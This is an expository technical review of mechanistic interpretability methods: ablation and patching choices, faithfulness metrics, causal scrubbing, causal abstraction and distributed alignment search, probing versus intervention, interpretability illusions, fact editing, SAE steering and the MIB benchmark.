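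This also explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs in tiny transformers built to run known programs. One calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so resampling that connection changes nothing, although zeroing it breaks the model. The list of correct connections assumed zeroing, so ACDC scored lower for leaving out a connection that had no effect when resampled. When Miller and colleagues matched the list to the ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

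**The corrupted prompt.** To corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a researcher could change the second "John" to "Mary". This changes the answer but keeps both names and still repeats one, so patching finds parts that distinguish the giver from the receiver. Changing the names to Alice, Bob and Charlie removes the repetition, so patching also finds the parts that detect repeated names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because they show what each component tracks. To confirm a supposed circuit, they recommend a set of prompts that varies everything the circuit deals with.

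**The metric.** Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent in one context and from 30 to 76 per cent in another. Measured by probability, a component that always adds the same amount can therefore look trivial or decisive depending on the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but it can also credit a patch that only does damage. Suppose a patch disrupts the Italian run so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" both end up with a logit of 8. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0 and the patch scores 0.33, even though the logit of "Paris" fell from 11 to 8. Checking the two logits separately reveals the damage.

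Researchers can intervene on whole components or, as in path patching, on single connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two in five models that copy a token from an earlier repeated sequence. When only the connections that the search had selected under every condition were left intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When all outgoing connections from the same components were left intact, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 0.85 in the largest model, where testing whole components would have made a seriously incomplete set of connections look nearly perfect.

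The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares the sizes of circuits made of components and circuits made of connections by counting each component as all of its outgoing connections. It also calculates faithfulness at several circuit sizes, which gives researchers less room to choose a size that makes their results look better.

### How much faithfulness scores vary

Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference. Depending on the method, the score could go above 100 per cent or below 0, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. When they used average activations to ablate every connection outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent. This is worrying because that test matches the original hypothesis most closely.

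Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average and were higher for one order of the names than for the other.

The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The circuit recovers $2.5/2.5 = 100$ per cent if we average first and then divide, but $(75+200)/2 = 137.5$ per cent if we divide first and then average. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores for their circuit.

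The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was near zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

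In another of their tests, Pythia-2.8B had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When all its activations are replaced with averages, the model gets about a third right, as expected from guessing. When they are instead resampled from an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because the new activations encode a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero under this second test. Researchers had proposed it only as the place where the model recalls the sport, so this score doesn't refute their claim. It does show that resampling can add misleading information as well as remove useful information.

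Later studies have found similar variation. *Circuit Condensation* reports circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions and tests them with activations from corrupted prompts. When tested with average activations instead, the circuits scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), faithfulness was 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

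But some results hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that must infer from examples that each answer should be one more than the true sum. Ablating the proposed heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0, and the model instead gave the true sum 100 per cent of the time. This happened whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt. Such agreement is better evidence than a high score from any single method.

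### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

These tests identify which parts matter, but a researcher can find the right parts and still misunderstand what they do. Path patching partly addresses this problem. Suppose changing A alters the output of C, and B sits between them. A might influence C only through B, or it might influence C directly while B adjusts the signal. Patching whole components can give the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct connection from A to C has an effect only in the second case.

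Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of what a model's parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is based on the idea that an explanation implies which activations can be replaced without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think that one component holds the sum of the first two and later components add the third. The component should then hold 5 on both $2+3+4$ and $1+4+7$. If we run the network on $2+3+4$ but replace the component's activation with the one from $1+4+7$, the network should still answer 9. If the component holds only the first number, the replacement changes the 2 to a 1 and the network answers 8.

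In a full test, the researcher makes many such replacements at once. Components that are irrelevant according to the explanation receive activations from random inputs, and the researcher measures how much of the original performance remains.

The most rigorous version treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this version impractical, as Miller and colleagues note. Causal scrubbing is also hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with few connections to make their circuits easier to understand. Even one of causal scrubbing's conditions proved much harder to satisfy than a test with average activations. The researchers used averages and argue that this is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also checked that ablating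 the parts they considered relevant destroyed performance.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same, as predicted. An interchange intervention can also test predicted changes. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs one of its variables with some part of the network, and replaces that part's activations with those from a second input. The researcher also sets the paired variable to its value on the second input. The explanation passes if the network and the algorithm then give the same answer.

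For the three-number network, the algorithm computes $s = a + b$, then $s + c$. We run the network on a base input, $2+3+4$, and patch the component that supposedly holds $s$ with its activation from a source input, $6+1+2$. In the algorithm, $s$ becomes 7 while $c$ remains 4, so the network should output 11, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the component holds only $a$, the network should output $6+3+4 = 13$ instead.

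Here are four such interventions, with invented results:

| Base | Source | Prediction if it holds $a+b$ | Prediction if it holds $a$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 6 + 1 + 2 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 + 1 + 3 | 2 + 2 + 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 + 7 + 2 | 4 + 7 + 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 + 3 + 1 | 0 + 8 + 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. It is $3/4 = 0.75$ for the first explanation and $1/4 = 0.25$ for the second. The third row can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the second number is the same in the base and the source. In the fourth row the patch had no effect, since $3+3+1$ is 7 anyway.

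Causal abstraction is the ideal behind this score. In the definition used by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, an algorithm $H$ is an abstraction of a network $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets part $I$ of the network to $i$,

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

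Here $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's values. We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the input and the change first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values.

Large networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report IIA to measure how close they come. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In a large model, researchers can test only a sample of these interventions. Geiger (2025) shows that activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and several other methods can all be expressed in terms of causal abstraction.

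### Learning where to intervene

Early versions of this test required researchers to guess which neurons to pair with which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who guess wrong can miss structure that exists.

Geiger and colleagues show how this can happen with a network that outputs "yes" when both its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. Its two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

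$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The output is "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The neurons $(h_1, h_2)$ are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ on the base input $(0,1)$ and $(0.60, 1.28)$ on the source input $(1,1)$. Replacing the value of $x_1$ with the source's should make both inputs 1 and change the answer to "yes". But if we patch only the first neuron, the total is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$ and the answer remains "no". This doesn't by itself show that the network fails to represent $x_1$.

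It does, along the direction $u = (0.94, 0.34)$. To patch only this direction, we replace the base activation $h$ with

$$h + (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\,u$$

where $h'$ is the source activation. In this case $u \cdot h = 0$ and $u \cdot h' = 1$, so the neurons become $(0.60, 1.28)$. The total is 1.88 and the answer is "yes", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from examples:

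1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Take a base and a source input, and calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs with a matrix $R$. Copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Measure how far the network's answer is from the algorithm's, and use gradient descent to adjust $R$.

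This training changes only $R$ and leaves the network and the algorithm fixed. The remaining dimensions keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that reserves some of them for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later method, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

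Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and answers "yes" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. The natural algorithm is to check each pair and compare the results. DAS found directions in the first layer for the two checks with an IIA of 1.00. The best groups of whole neurons scored 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned directions scored 0.73. When they instead tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS reached only about 0.5, roughly chance, so it could not make just any algorithm fit this network.

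DAS has more freedom in larger networks. Geiger and colleagues also applied it to networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. IIA was no better than chance in small networks, but it rose above chance when the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. A high IIA in a large model is therefore more convincing if a random network of the same size scores much lower. IIA should also be measured on inputs that DAS wasn't trained on. The published scores for the matching task were the best of three runs on the training data. Some researchers suspect that patching a learned direction can also activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

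Even a perfect score can leave the meaning of a direction unclear. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. Within that part, they then found the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing the two words there rather than whether one implies the other. In the matching network, the same check found no representation of the individual objects.

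### Comparing every step

IIA measures only whether the final answers agree. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, want the intermediate steps to agree as well. They require four things from the analyst:

- a division of the network into consecutive steps
- an explanation in the form of a program with the same number of steps
- a function $\alpha_i$ for each step that translates the network's activations into the program's values, much as a probe does
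- a function $\gamma_i$ that translates the program's values back into activations

The explanation must then satisfy four conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

| | Program run from the beginning | Program run for one step |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate values agree** | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| **Final answer survives replacement** | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

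Write $t_{1..i}$ for the network's first $i$ steps, $h_{1..i}$ for the program's, and $\alpha_0$ for the translation of the input. Prefix equivalence requires that, for every $i$,

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

and prefix replaceability requires that

$$\Pr\big[t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

In the second condition, the program does the first $i$ steps and the network does the rest. The component versions test a single step by running the program on the network's own intermediate values. Testing each step separately isn't enough, because the errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on a different 5 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on half of them.

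To estimate $\epsilon$, the analyst counts failures on test inputs and takes the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that predicts whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has five variables and ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$". The model was 99.76 per cent accurate. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer test different combinations of true and false values for the variables, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

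They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any combination on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which also allow some combinations to make a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

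A researcher who looked only at the final answers would choose the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. The decision trees are also wrong about at least one neuron on a fair number of formulas, so neither description is complete.

Palumbo and colleagues also show that causal scrubbing and IIA can't distinguish a component that holds $x$ from one that holds $1/x$, because any replacement that preserves $x$ also preserves $1/x$. Their own conditions can distinguish the two only if the translations have to be simple, for example linear. Otherwise the analyst can put the calculation of $1/x$ inside $\alpha$. Lan and colleagues cite a similar worry that causal abstraction becomes too permissive without limits on the translation.

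The choice of translation affected Palumbo and colleagues' results. Their $\alpha$ counts a neuron as active when its activation is above 0.5, but their $\gamma$ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the decision trees' predictions changed about a quarter of the final answers.

Redundancy is a problem here too. If two parallel components do the same calculation and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing either one alone changes nothing, as in the OR network. A proper test has to replace them together, and Palumbo and colleagues have no efficient way to do that for every combination of components.

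Finally, the analyst has to decide when two intermediate values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues checked an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition with Fourier transforms. They found no failures when they treated intermediate values as equal if those values had the same effect on everything afterwards. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every input.

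## How locating a concept differs from verifying its causal role

Many claims about neural networks rest on the following inference: a probe can decode concept $C$ from the activations at place $P$, so the network uses $C$ at $P$. A toy network shows why this doesn't follow. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and outputs one number:

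$$h = (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network's output always equals its input $x$. A probe on either $h_1$ or $h_3$ recovers $x$ perfectly, but only $h_3$ affects the output, because the weight on $h_1$ is zero. The two units have the same activation on every input, so we can't use a probe to determine which one the network uses.

Real networks can hold a lot of information that they don't use. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on any later layer. Activations along these directions can still vary with the input.

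### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the inference on BERT. They removed information that a probe could decode from the last layer, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. If a linear classifier finds a property along a direction $w$ of length 1, replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

makes that classifier useless. Another classifier may still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new one on the altered activations, removed what it found, and continued until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

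Removing dozens or hundreds of directions could damage any model, whatever those directions contain, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
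| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could tell where phrases start and end far better than chance, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing coarse part of speech hurt prediction much more than removing random directions did, so this property clearly mattered. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt prediction, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

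The control shows that the fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent in the first row is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it appears. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random left an accuracy of only 12 per cent, so most of the fall probably had nothing to do with grammar.

Removing the property can also remove other information that correlates with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations.

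BERT may still use phrase boundaries. It may use them in earlier layers, or in a form that a linear classifier can't find and the method therefore doesn't remove. In these tests BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. These effects are small, but in the direction one would expect if BERT uses the information a little.

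### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder of three levels, which require increasingly strong evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ladder to interpretability. They want researchers to state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. A probe estimates how well a classifier can decode a concept. Probing cannot measure how much the output would change if the concept changed, which is a different estimand.

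The main example is refusal. Let $y = 1$ if a model refuses a request and $y = 0$ if it complies, and let $h$ be the model's activations at some layer.

A layer's activations $h$ have an **association** with refusal $y$ if they predict it, meaning $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Refusal is then decodable from the layer, but the layer may not compute it. For example, an earlier layer might detect hostile wording and affect both $h$ and the decision to refuse by separate routes.

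**Intervention.** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Here researchers compare $p(y)$ with

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets $h$ to $\tilde{h}$ instead of letting the prompt determine it. A difference shows that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

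A **counterfactual** question is about a single run of the model. For example, if the model complied with a harmful request in prompt $x_0$, what change to its activations $h$ would have made it refuse? The estimand is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, the output on that prompt if $h$ had been $\tilde{h}$. Extending the answer to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues say activation patching usually provides only interventional evidence, even when authors describe it in counterfactual terms. A counterfactual claim also requires a structural model, which specifies how the variables affect each other and what stays fixed.

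This seems too strict for some questions. A network with fixed weights is already an exact model of how its activations affect each other. If we want to know which logits GPT-2 would have produced on a given prompt with different activations in layer 5, we can substitute those activations and run the prompt again. It is much harder to say whether a model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because we first have to decide which activations count as recognition and what else should change with them. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as open.

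### Whether ablation shows necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe removing a part from a clean run as a test of whether the part is necessary. Joshi and colleagues disagree, at least on paper. They define necessity as a counterfactual about a specific prompt,

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

and conclude that ordinary interventional evidence can't establish it. But they also recommend Heimersheim and Nanda's test as a practical step towards establishing it.

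Part of the disagreement is about averages. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly, and ablating a head lowers its accuracy to 60 per cent. The head was then necessary, in the sense of the formula, for the right answer on 40 per cent of the prompts. Readers can't identify those prompts from the average, but the researcher has run every prompt and could report the results separately.

An ablation result depends on the replacement value, and backup heads can make a part of the model unnecessary even if that part alone produces the behavior in a normal run. An author can therefore reasonably call a part "necessary" based on an ablation if they also report the prompts and the replacement value.

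### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 50 papers containing 186 claims. They assigned each claim two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. A paper that used only a probe but wrote that a model "encodes" a concept would have wording two rungs above its evidence. One claim had no empirical method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5 per cent) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 63 per cent. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the stronger wording.

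Language models did nearly all of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and scored them under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. Humans mainly defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers.

The annotators agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had hoped for at least 0.6, and found 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for the rung of the wording. Agreement on the annotators' confidence in their own scores was 0.11, close to chance. Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but with so little agreement on confidence, this pattern may be specific to that model.

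The proportion of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, depending on the annotator. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42 per cent of claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

The overall rate depends heavily on how the rules treat common words. They count "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" under association. The rules also put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes". Accepting the 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases such as "the circuit" would lower the overall rate to 47.0 per cent. The audit is good evidence that the field's wording is loose, but "about half" is a rough figure. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

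### When a successful patch misleads

The converse inference starts from an intervention. A researcher changes a direction at $P$, sees the network behave as if concept $C$ had changed, and concludes that the direction represents $C$. This inference is safer because the direction at least has some effect on the output, but it can also fail.

Return to the toy network with the input $x = 1$, so that $h = (1, 0, 1)$. We want it to behave as if the input were 5, for which $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$ at all:

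$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, so this patch also works perfectly. But the network doesn't normally send any information to the output through $h_1$ or $h_2$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected and $h_2$ dormant. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to push $h_2$ to a value it never takes on real inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

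They report the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second, and they used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this. They searched once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once among the neurons of that layer's MLP, which seemed to play no significant part in the task. The scores below are the average percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The patch is meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and the model tends to do so when the score is above 100 per cent.

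| What they patched | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| The whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching all the neurons together slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers eliminated most of the effect. None of this happened in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it, so information can't bypass the patch. They even found a direction with a stronger effect among the MLP's neurons after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Such a direction seems unlikely to represent anything the MLP had learned.

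### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is $h_3$, the unit that actually carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is the sum of a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies $h_3$ as an illusion too.

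However, the result depends on the length of the connected part. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and the connected part is shorter. When we rescale it to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, which has length 1, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion worse, but in this example it makes the illusion disappear.

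This doesn't fix the test in the toy network. The connected part of the illusory direction $v$ also points along $(0, 2, 1)$, so $v$ passes too after rescaling. The network has only one output number, which makes it too simple for the test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

The reply's more general objection doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, and there is no reason to expect later layers to respond to all of that variation. A direction that faithfully represents a concept can therefore have a disconnected part. The toy network can also be described with the axes of its hidden layer rotated, in which case the illusory direction takes over the role of $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues had already noted this, but they pointed out that the same rotation in a real transformer would mix the MLP's neurons with the residual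 stream and so would no longer support a claim about the MLP.

The two groups also disagree about how much the MLP result matters. The patch changed the predicted name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent 46.7 per cent reduction in the logit difference is large for one component, and that three such components together would reliably change the answer. On average, the right name is initially about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The reduction would leave it only about six or seven times as likely, so the patch has a real effect even though it rarely changes the top prediction.

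Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions when they changed facts in a larger model, such as the city where a landmark stands. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection here, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Training then only has to find a direction that makes the model output the second answer, and that direction would probably fail on other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

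When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream changed the answer as predicted 70 per cent of the time, while patching the MLP did so 4 per cent of the time. Both groups therefore place the information in the residual stream, and much of their dispute is about what to call the MLP result.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Researchers have also tried to permanently change the facts a model stores by editing its weights. They first used causal tracing to locate the facts, then edited MLPs in the layers it identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work.

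In causal tracing, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the proportion of the lost probability that returns.

Hase and colleagues applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix. At layer 6, where ROME is normally applied to this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance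 in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures slightly understate tracing's value, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little for methods and tasks with more variation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. It did best when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with little practical use.

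Tracing and editing are both interventions, so the mismatch is not simply one between correlation and causation. Researchers use tracing to find where the model carries a fact during a normal run, and editing to find where a change is enough to replace that fact. Many layers may be able to override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit may be no evidence for a claim about location, and that their results don't refute the claims based on tracing.

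Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that had nothing to do with the fact. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, so for neuron activations $z$ the output gains the term $(b\cdot z)\,a$, a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. A patch along a single direction adds a similar term. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that often reproduced ROME's edits well, but the success score fell below 0.001 when they removed the disconnected part of those directions.

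### Concepts that separate until someone steers them

An intervention can also change several other concepts along with the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using about 380,000 generated sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

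The features separated the concepts well by the usual correlational measures. Most features predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature would affect only the concept it predicted.

For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they steered the feature that correlated with it most. A probe on the model's last layer measured the change $\Delta$ in the log-odds of every value. They defined the selectivity of the feature for value $i$ as

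$$\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of all the *other* concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the training data. Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it often moved unrelated ones as well.

A feature can affect a concept other than its own without interfering with other features. Suppose that steering a sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and of "past tense" by 1, and that steering a tense feature raises "past tense" by 3. If steering both raises "past tense" by 4, the effects add up, but the sentiment feature still changes the tense. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of steering two features together were almost exactly additive, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 between the predicted and actual effects. So a lack of interaction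 between two features isn't evidence that each one controls a single concept.

The selectivity scores are better than they look. The score for "past tense" divides the change in the intended value by the total change in nine values of other concepts, so a score of 0.3 means that the intended value changed 2.7 times as much as the average unrelated one. The steering also set each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, and weaker steering might be more selective. The effects were measured with a probe on the last layer, which is only a proxy for what the model would write. The experiment still shows that good correlational scores don't guarantee selective control, even with just four concepts and perfect labels.

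### A benchmark that scores localisation by intervention

If probes and correlations are poor guides to causal role, methods for locating concepts or circuits should be judged by interventions. The benchmark *MIB* judges them this way in two tracks, one for circuits and one for causal variables. Its four tasks are indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a model trained to contain a known circuit.

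In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$ of them, patches the rest from a counterfactual input, and computes the normalised faithfulness $f$ of the resulting circuit $C_k$. It repeats this for ten values of $k$ from 0.001 to 1 and estimates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

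A higher CPR is better and means that the circuits perform the task well. A CMD closer to zero is better and means that the circuits closely match the full model, including any parts that make its answers worse. Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the range of sizes. A method can therefore score well without being able to find a small circuit.

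A version of attribution patching that computes gradients in several steps did best overall. On the task with Mary and John, its CMD (lower is better) was between 0.00 and 0.04 in all four ordinary models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. One method that makes no interventions, and instead measures the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input, scored 0.28 in GPT-2 but 0.84 in Llama, worse than random.

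Exact patching of individual connections was surprisingly unreliable. Its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen. In the model with the known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than a random ranking did. *MIB* suggests that this may be partly because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of cutting many together.

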